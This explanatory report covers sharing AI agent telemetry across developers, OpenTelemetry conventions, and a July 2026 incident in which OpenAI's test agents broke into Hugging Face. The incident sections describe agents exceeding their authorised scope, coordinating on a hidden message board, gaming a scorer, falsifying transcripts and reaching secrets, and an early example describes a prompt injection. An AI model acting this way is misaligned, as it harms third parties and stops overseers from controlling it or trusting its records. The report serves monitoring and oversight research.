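# Monitoring AI systems across developers: what records can be shared and who holds them

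## What AI systems record, and which company holds each part

AI telemetry is the record that an AI system produces about itself while it runs. It covers how often people used the system, what they asked for, what it produced and which other programs it used. Companies collect telemetry to find faults, bill customers and catch misuse. It has become more important with the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, such as a browser, a database or a payment service, with little human help. Telemetry is often the only way to find out how an agent caused harm.

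Several companies usually have a part in one agent's work, and rival companies make the models, so the records are scattered. Monitoring across developers would mean combining enough of these records to get a pooled view of the whole fleet, which here means all running copies of AI systems, whoever made them. Nobody appears to operate a full system of that kind, though there are a handful of partial arrangements and many more proposals.

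### Counts, logs and traces

The simplest telemetry is a count. For example, counts might show that a bank's agent ran 3,000 checks on Tuesday and that an automatic filter flagged 60 of them. A log is a more detailed file, with a dated entry for each event. A trace links the entries for a single task in order, so an engineer can follow the task from the opening instruction to the last action.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists faults in agents that checking only the final response can miss: going round in circles, calling unnecessary tools, and reaching a correct answer through an unsafe action. A count of completed tasks would score the last of these as a success.

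*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want in a trace. The list includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model), the user's request, and any outside material the agent took in, such as a web page. It also includes the model's output and, often, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. Tool calls are recorded as requests to other programs, along with what those programs returned. The harness, the software around the model that passes it tools and instructions, has its own entries, such as those from filters that check outputs. Timestamps and labels for the session and model version link these records. Ezell and colleagues also want a record of permissions, showing whose credentials the agent used and how it got them.

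The reasoning text is the system's self-report, and Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always match the process that produced the action. A tool call is firmer evidence because the tool's owner may have a matching record of the call.

### One task, five companies

Suppose a bank uses an agent to check a new client, a small furniture importer. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. It rents the model from a cloud company, the host, which runs the model on its machines. Another company, the developer, trained the model. The agent reads the importer's application, looks up the directors in a commercial database and opens the importer's website. The database company is the tool provider. One page of the website contains text, invisible to human visitors, that instructs any AI agent to rate the company as low-risk. The agent does so, and the bank opens the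 account.

Security researchers call this trick a prompt injection. Each of the five companies now has some record of the task.

| Company | What it can keep | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank (deployer) | Nearly the whole trace, if its harness stores one: application, prompts, fetched pages, tool calls, permissions, final rating | How the developer trained the model; whether the same page fooled other banks |
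| Cloud company (host) | Volume of use; the prompts and outputs that pass through its machines, for some weeks or not at all | What the bank did with the rating; the database company's own records |
| Developer | Training and version history; prompts and outputs when it serves the model itself | Often the entire exchange, when another company hosts the model |
| Database company (tool provider) | The search for the directors' names, the account that made it, the time, the answer | The purpose of the search; the agent's reasoning; the hidden text |
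| Importer's website | A visit: time, network address, pages fetched | Whose agent it was, or whether it was an agent at all; the rating |

Only the bank can reconstruct the event from its own files, and only if it stored the fetched page. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), logs from a tool provider, such as the database company, are better for seeing what effects the tool itself had, while a deployer's logs are better for seeing how the tool changed the agent's behaviour. The website's log may not show whether the visitor was an agent or a person, because agent identifiers (labels by which different parties could recognise the same agent) are not yet in standard use.

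The entries in the host and developer rows depend on the model and the contract, and can change from month to month. The best-documented case is Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud company AWS through which customers use many developers' models. Until June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts and outputs on Bedrock stayed with AWS and the developers never saw them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then required customers using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let AWS send it their prompts and outputs. Anthropic would hold this data for 30 days and could have staff review it. It wanted the data for safety reasons, to catch new kinds of attack that its automatic filters might miss. Regulated firms objected. Hospitals, for example, had signed health-data agreements with AWS but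 had none with Anthropic for this route. Three days after launch, AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export-control directive.

Fable 5 returned on different terms. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs of Fable 5 and its successors for up to 30 days, AWS staff may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. AWS keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

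Anthropic and OpenAI both now want to move the records to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Wells Fargo, a real bank with roughly the same problem as the invented one, helped to shape the scheme, which Anthropic is rolling out in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI is testing its own system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it.

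This is good for the bank but mixed for anyone who hopes to join records across companies, because each customer that adopts such a scheme becomes another record holder with its own keys and lawyers.

### Three kinds of information, and how much each gives away

A trace covers one task, so understanding how AI systems affect a whole economy requires other information as well. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this information into three kinds. Model integration and usage information covers which companies build on a model and how heavily they use it, such as the volume of requests from each industry. Hosts usually have this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a finished product, such as screening job applicants or giving medical advice, and is usually held by the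 company that makes the product. Impact and incident information covers what happened to people as a result, including near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Much of it comes from outside the AI companies, through surveys of the people affected or public statistics.

Stein and colleagues argue that the value of data on integration, application usage and impacts comes from linking them. For example, if banks began to turn away honest importers, that would be an impact. To explain it, someone would have to know that the banks use agents for client checks (application usage) and that most of those agents run on the same model (integration). The paper is a proposal, and its table lists data points that governments could start to request from companies.

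Whether a company will share a record depends a good deal on how much the record reveals. Roughly, counts reveal the least and full traces the most, with threat indicators and incident summaries in between.

Counts reveal the least, but they can still cause harm. Stein and colleagues warn that usage figures by industry or region could show competitors gaps in the market. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), which proposes a record format for AI coding agents, notes that managers could use even simple figures, such as the number of turns, retries and dollars per programmer, to rank or surveil staff.

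A threat indicator is a clue that lets others recognise an attack, such as the address of the importer's page or the wording of its hidden instruction. The bank could share it with every other bank without disclosing anything about its client. Sharing it does disclose that someone tried the attack on this bank and, if the attacker obtains the list of indicators, that defenders have noticed.

Incident summaries describe an event in prose, with the model version, the tools and perhaps a redacted extract from the log. They often leave out the information that explains the failure. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe what happened but don't include the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts or the reasoning text.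 An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two failures might well need different fixes.

Full traces would settle such questions, but they also contain sensitive information. A trace from the bank would include the directors' personal details and possibly a working password for the database. *Tracing the Messy Middle* lists source code, file paths and credentials among the things found in coding agents' transcripts. Removing names doesn't fully protect people's identities, because the times and details of an agent's actions can be enough to identify the person using it.

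### Why the records stay apart

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the obstacles. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The report divides monitoring into six categories (functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts) and lists many difficulties, some specific to one category and some common to all.

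One common difficulty is what Rao and colleagues call an "immature information sharing ecosystem". Participants did not know what measurements companies in a supply chain should share with each other, or when. Some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. According to papers in the review, no central body exists to receive reports, and participants complained that public incident tracking depends on what makes the news.

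Activity logs may contain personal data, which a company cannot lawfully share without consent. Privacy promises to business customers may block sharing even where the law allows it. Companies also fear that disclosure will expose them to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets, and they gain little by reporting their own incidents. Several participants asked whether anyone could review system logs without invading users' privacy.

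Tracing a fault can be hard even within a single company, because large AI services run across many machines and their logs are scattered across those machines. A company that can't trace a fault through its own system is poorly placed to trace one through another company's. Naveed and colleagues found similar fragmentation in the 94 sources they reviewed. They divide a running system into five layers, from data preparation to the business application, and none of the sources covers all five.

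NIST AI 800-4 reports what practitioners say, which is useful but limited evidence. The workshop quotations are anonymous and come from notes. The document does not measure how often sharing fails or what harm the failures cause, and its main point about personal data comes from one earlier paper. The workshops took place more than a year before the dispute over Bedrock, so participants could not assess the arrangements under which customers now hold the logs.

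### What joined records could show

Three sorts of event would be hard for any one company to see. In the simplest, a single actor uses several developers' models. A fraudster might ask one model how banks check importers, have another draft a company history, and use a third to write the hidden text. Each request looks fairly ordinary to the developer that receives it, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the three accounts. Nobody outside the companies can say how common this is, and each developer sees only its own share.

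Another is a failure common to several models. If the importer's page fools agents from three developers, each bank has one odd approval and each developer has at most an isolated complaint. Stein and colleagues describe a slower version, in which companies across an industry screen job applications with the same few AI systems. Applicants whom one system treats unfairly then face the same treatment everywhere they apply.

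Agents can also affect each other through shared memory. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how false information in that memory can spread to many users over days or weeks, while monitoring that checks one session at a time does not detect it. Agents might also collude, for example when they set prices. To detect collusion, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging the messages between agents, their actions (bids, prices, calls to other software) and everything they write to or read from shared memory. That advice is for a platform that designs the whole deployment. When the agents belong to different companies, no one can turn on all those logs.

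Drawing on 14 expert interviews, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Signals in the Noise* that public information can partly reveal AI systems operating outside human control, without the companies' records. The best example is the Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which examined more than 183,000 conversations that users had posted publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. Without any company's help, it found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting round safeguards, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. But people post the conversations that surprise them, so the count doesn't show how common such incidents are across all AI systems in use, and growth in users or public interest could explain some of the rise. Bollinger and colleagues accept that much of the most useful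 evidence, such as model telemetry and the logs of calls to models, is closed to the public.

They also point out that advanced models run on the machines of a small number of cloud companies, so those companies are the natural place to look. They say the firms that could see such traffic are not watching for AI safety risks. Bedrock seems to be a partial exception, because AWS does run abuse detection and holds traffic from two rival developers' models. That makes AWS about as close to a cross-developer holder as the public documents show. But it has separate rules for each developer's models, those rules concern breaches of terms of use, and for many models it keeps nothing. AWS's logs also would not cover models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with suitable hardware can run those privately.

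### What monitoring costs, and whether to restrict agents instead

Keeping and checking these records costs money even before anyone shares them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, also use the example of a bank that checks new clients. The bank has to pay for storing and processing the records, running automatic checks, and having people review what the checks flag. They think that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call soon becomes impractical. The automatic checks also take computing power, and Anthropic found that its classifiers could add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. With the invented figures from earlier, reviewing 60 flagged cases a day at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours of staff time a day, and the reviewers would need to know banking rules well enough to tell a defensible judgement from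 a discriminatory one.

Anthropic doesn't charge for its new scheme, but customers who keep the logs in their own cloud account pay their cloud provider for storing and reading them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose watching some agents more closely than others. An agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loans. Checks can also run in stages. Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving heavier analysis for the small share that looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen also mention sampling, which network engineers use when they log, for example, one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for measuring volume but is poor at catching rare events. If a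 bank kept one agent action in a thousand at random, an attack of ten steps would have about a 1% chance of leaving even one entry.

Srikumar and Nguyen consider whether, given such costs, it would be better to restrict agents than to monitor them, by running them in a sandbox (a closed environment with no route to outside systems) and giving them only the powers the task requires. They argue that restrictions matter but work only against failures that someone has predicted, and that monitoring is for the others. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case that supports both sides. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS that was supposed to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. A rule against deletion would have prevented the outage, but only if someone had thought of that risk beforehand.

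The bank's agent is harder to restrict, because it has to read websites that strangers wrote and its job requires every power it used. The reply is therefore a reasonably good argument for keeping records, but there is less support for the claim that live monitoring catches failures in time. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The reply also doesn't yet justify sharing records, since a bank can monitor its own agents without telling anyone. The case for sharing is strongest when an agent's actions reach other companies' systems, as they did in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

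## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: agents that coordinated out of sight

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies store and share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems that serve its customers. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had meant to keep them in a sandbox without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

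The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of them are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident.

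The fullest account of how the agents communicated is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a store of software packages that they all used. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

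OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce correct flags without doing the tasks. However, they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the flags would have passed. METR had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, with the scorer as the main motive for about 60%. METR did not check those labels closely, and the two motives clearly overlapped. The motive still matters for monitoring, because an agent that wants to fool a scorer has a reason to falsify its own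 record.

### Ten weeks, by date

On 12 May an agent in a training run posted the first message, asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections in turn to find a way in. Staff traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

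The agents' traffic brought the package store down on 4 July. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. In response, staff took the store offline and rebuilt it, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that a message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these weeks as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

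On 8 July agents found another way to leave messages, this time in the rebuilt store. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet (METR reports two, OpenAI 14) and posted them to the board. The break-in followed on 11 July. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents had been using a Modal customer's sandbox as a staging post.

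Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this reply is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

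OpenAI (2026) announced the finding on 21 July and later amended its account several times. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on outside services and that Astra, its next model, was not involved. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs. The reports were 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

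### Who held which records

| Party | Records | What they showed | When it understood them | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Traces with reasoning text, the message board, network and security alerts | Nearly the whole attack, including the planning | The board, in part, on 27 June; the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | What Hugging Face had detected |
| Hugging Face | Logs of its own servers, accounts and credentials | What the intruder did inside its systems; the name of an OpenAI server | The intrusion by 13 July; its source on 20 July | The agents' reasoning, the board and the test |
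| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 traces and a copy of the main board, all from OpenAI | Coordination, motive and tampering | Between 29 July and late August | Events outside the agreed dates; the main model itself |

Hugging Face's forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from the company's logs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but nothing on Hugging Face's servers could have revealed that the agents were worried about a scorer, which was recorded in the reasoning text that OpenAI had.

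METR's three investigators depended on OpenAI for everything they read. They worked at its offices for six days over three visits and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts (METR's word for traces that include the reasoning text) and then about 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion.

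To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. METR drew another 100 messages, matched 93 to the exact action that produced them, and attributed six more to agents in the set. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This test is the best reason to trust METR's figures, because without it METR would have described the attack from a sample that left out most of the activity.

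OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. METR could not run the internal research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were out of scope, so the report is strong evidence about what the agents did but offers almost none about how well OpenAI behaved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it knows of no important cut that the report doesn't mention. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the raw reasoning text. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing such terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get, by law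 if necessary. METR says it was conscious, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

### Missing, unread, false and unshared records

The records failed in four ways, and each needs a different repair.

Some of the agents' activity went unrecorded because they ran in containers, which are closed-off environments for running software, and when a container restarted, the latest part of the transcript could disappear. METR estimates that 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board was lost this way. Agents also passed some files to each other through outside services other than the main board. The transcripts gave start and end times for each run but not for individual actions, so METR had to estimate those from moments when an agent happened to see the date. When METR tested this method on known times, the typical error was 12 seconds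 and the largest was about nine hours. An investigator would need more reliable timestamps to match the transcripts with another company's logs.

Leaving the records unread did more damage. The agents were frank in their reasoning text. One noted that the user had authorised an attack on the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its own task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which went on to alert anyone.

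OpenAI had been monitoring reasoning text for some time, but mainly in the coding agents its staff used, and much less in research tests. It says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI is judging its own product, and it improved the detection after learning what to look for. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and on 27 June staff received one, found the message board and let the test continue. To prevent this, OpenAI has a new rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which may matter more than the better detector.

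The records were hard to read even after the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so METR had AI agents read most of them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and made errors that METR took some time to notice. For example, one summary didn't make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

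METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Every case it found was a small test and easy to spot. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success during the dates under review. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in some kind of tampering. Their stated aim was always to deceive the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people, though a false entry misleads human readers too.

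OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, since METR got its transcripts from OpenAI. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a separate copy, but neither report says so, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. Whether the logs were affected matters because OpenAI's new monitoring relies on them.

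Finally, the two companies did not put their records together. For a week after 13 July, Hugging Face knew what had happened but not whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. Hugging Face had an early clue on 10 July, when its automatic defences rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. The companies were in contact about the incident on 17 July, but it took three more days and a request about stolen credentials to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents.

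### Why concealment is worse for a pooled view

When an agent falsifies its record, the missing entries are the ones a monitor is trying to count. A payment server that crashes may also lose an hour of entries, but it loses them regardless of what they contain, and an engineer can usually estimate the loss from the gap or from another system's copy. Suppose three developers each report how often their agents broke out of a sandbox, and each had ten cases, all of which the agents concealed. The pooled total would be zero, and it would look more reliable than any one company's zero because it rests on three sources.

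Combining sources helps when they miss different things. If two monitors each independently miss 10% of harmful acts, only 1% will escape both, but if they miss the same acts, 10% will escape both and the second monitor adds nothing. The figure could well be closer to 10% for models with similar training, because they may conceal the same things and, when developers use them as monitors, overlook the same things.

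The July transcripts contain some evidence of this among copies of one model. METR found at least three agents that seem to have falsified entries on their own before another agent published a method that spread. Two agents apparently invented the same system of personal mailboxes about five hours apart. Agents also understood one another's clipped messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks.

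There is less evidence about other developers' agents. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents. It has also recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. So the misbehaviour is not limited to OpenAI. It is unknown whether different companies' models would conceal it in the same way, and combining the agents' own records could not answer that.

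Agents falsified the record of their actions but, as far as METR could tell, did not falsify their reasoning text, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning text, so they haven't learned to treat it as something a scorer judges. Such text does not always match the process behind an action, as Ezell and colleagues point out, but investigators could compare it here with what the agents did next, and it was the most informative telemetry anyone had.

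Models may not keep reasoning this openly. OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model it connects to tools. If developers then train models to avoid whatever the monitors flag, the models could learn to keep doing it without mentioning it in their reasoning. The July transcripts come from only two models, so they can't show whether Astra or its successors will reason as openly.

### Records outside the agents' reach

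The obvious remedy is to keep records that the agent can't alter and compare them with its own account. The harness can log each tool call, the network can log each connection, and the affected party has its own logs of what arrived. If a transcript shows an agent waiting for a minute while the network log shows it uploading a file to Hugging Face, the mismatch is reason enough to investigate, and a reviewer can spot it without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

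The July case supports this fairly well. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from OpenAI's security and infrastructure monitoring, and none depended on what an agent wrote about itself. Hugging Face's logs were on another company's machines, and although the agents took an interest in their own transcripts, they did not rewrite those logs. METR used the same idea in its test of 100 messages. It checked the board against the transcripts and found that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

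But a log that starts outside the agents' reach may not stay there. Some agents got out of their containers, so a log kept on the host machine was no longer safe. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the package store and had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, so METR can't rule out that agents had already edited it, though it thinks this unlikely. A log is safer if a copy goes straight to a system that the agents can't reach, which in practice may mean another company's.

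Outside records also show what agents did without showing why. The agents sent their messages through the service that OpenAI had provided for fetching software packages, so much of this traffic would have looked like heavy but legitimate use to a network monitor. The affected party's records can also contain falsehoods, as when agents described malicious code submissions to Hugging Face as routine diagnostics. That party usually has nothing to record until the attack reaches it.

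### Would sharing between developers have helped?

The attack is a weak argument for pooling traces among developers, which probably would not have helped much, at least with the attack itself. All the agents were OpenAI's, so no other developer had traces to contribute. OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June with what its own staff had already found.

The attack is a much better argument for a channel between a developer and the companies its agents affect. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had first shared what they knew on 16 July, it would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack had ended three days earlier. But it might have protected OpenAI, because the agents didn't get furthest into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Some of those agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, and used key material that earlier agents had left behind.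 If the companies had compared a server name and a storage account on 16 or 17 July, OpenAI could have shut down ExploitGym two or three days sooner. Both are threat indicators, and sharing them would not have exposed any customer data or reasoning text.

Developers could also have warned each other about the behaviour. When OpenAI found the flaw in the package store, it told JFrog the next day, because software companies have an established practice for reporting flaws. It had no such practice for reporting that its agents had built a message board. A short notice in late May or June would have given other developers a reason to check their own package stores. A similar notice from a rival might have made OpenAI's staff less relaxed on 27 June. This is speculative, but such a notice would take little work and need not include any traces.

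OpenAI argues that the agents its customers use are safer than the ones in the test. In its preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and system prompt of a commercial product. If that holds up, attacks like this one should be much rarer in ordinary use, but they would also be harder to trace. In July, a single company ran all the agents and had kept most of their transcripts, and Hugging Face had the name of one of that company's servers. If the agents had belonged to several deployers and worked from rented machines, Hugging Face would have had the same 17,600 actions in its logs but no clear indication of which companies to contact.

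## A common format for agent records: OpenTelemetry and agent identifiers

If the July agents had belonged to several companies, somebody would have had to put those companies' records together before learning much from them. The work is tedious, and a mistake at one stage can undo the rest. Take the fraudster who divides his preparations among three developers' models, and suppose each developer's filters mark his account as slightly suspicious. To find out whether the three flags belong to one campaign, an analyst would go through roughly these steps:

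1. Collect the records. Each developer exports its entries for the flagged account, covering the same period.
2. Translate them into common field names. One developer may store the length of a prompt as "input_tokens" and another as "prompt_length", and a search for one name will miss the other.
3. Align the clocks. If one company's clock is 40 seconds fast, an answer can appear to come before its question. An event that two companies both recorded shows how far apart their clocks are.
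4. Match the actors, by deciding whether the three accounts belong to the same person or agent. The clues might be a payment card, a network address or a distinctive phrase.
5. Remove duplicates. One tool call can leave entries with the deployer, the host and the tool provider, and it should count once.
6. Score what remains, by estimating how likely it is that the events are connected.

A common format can handle most of the translation between developers' records and helps with duplicates, but it is much less useful for showing that three accounts belong to one person.

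### What the OpenTelemetry conventions define

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a standard way to produce and send telemetry. Two earlier projects merged to form it in 2019, and more than 12,000 people from over 2,800 companies have contributed, according to Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026). In April 2024 the project set up a group to agree on field names for generative AI.

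The basic unit is a span, which records one piece of work, such as a model call, with its start time, end time and a list of fields. Spans with the same trace ID make up one trace. These are some of the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*:

| Field | What it records | When a program should fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | The type of step, such as a chat or a tool call | Always |
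| gen_ai.provider.name | The service that supplied the model, such as OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock | Always |
| gen_ai.request.model | The model the program asked for | If available |
| gen_ai.response.model | The model that answered | Recommended |
| gen_ai.agent.id | A unique label for the agent | If applicable |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | The session | When available |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | The length of the prompt | Recommended |
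| gen_ai.input.messages | The text of the conversation | Only if the operator opts in |

Many services imitate OpenAI's interface while running other developers' models, so the recording software may fill in the provider field incorrectly. OpenTelemetry advises checking the model name and server address as well, which anyone counting incidents by developer would need to do.

The conventions also cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Without the conventions, the bank's agent and the database company's server would produce two unconnected traces. With them, the agent can send its trace ID with its request, and the server then records its own entry under the same ID. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) also describes a rule to prevent duplicates. If the agent's software has already recorded a tool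 call, the MCP software adds its details to that span instead of creating another. Both features work within a single task, so the fraudster's three sessions would have three unrelated trace IDs.

By default, spans leave out the text of prompts and answers. Operators can instead store the text in the span, or keep it elsewhere and put only a link in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the link for sensitive data. Links would also suit sharing between companies, which could exchange spans and require an investigator to request the text separately.

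### Who uses it so far

OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", so the names may change. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field and reorganised how programs record chat history. Programs built on earlier versions are supposed to keep the old names until someone switches them over, so two companies can both follow OpenTelemetry and still use different names for the same thing. When a name changes, a search that uses the old one stops finding anything but gives no error. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in mid-2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. Kovrr counted 614 changes in the repository, 80 of them from the previous 60 days.

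Most public information about adoption comes from companies that sell telemetry software. Greptime reports that Datadog, a monitoring company, was one of the first commercial platforms to support the newer fields. The most mature recording library covers calls to OpenAI's models from Python programs, and volunteers maintain others for Anthropic, Cohere and Bedrock. OpenTelemetry's list of providers includes Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, but being listed only means that a provider has an agreed label.

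Kovrr ran five coding agents on the same task and collected their records. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The share of fields with standard names ranged from 5% to 100%. Kovrr sells a product for joining such records, and the test was small, with six sessions on one task. But field names depend much more on the software than on the task, so the test is still good evidence that these agents don't yet use the same names.

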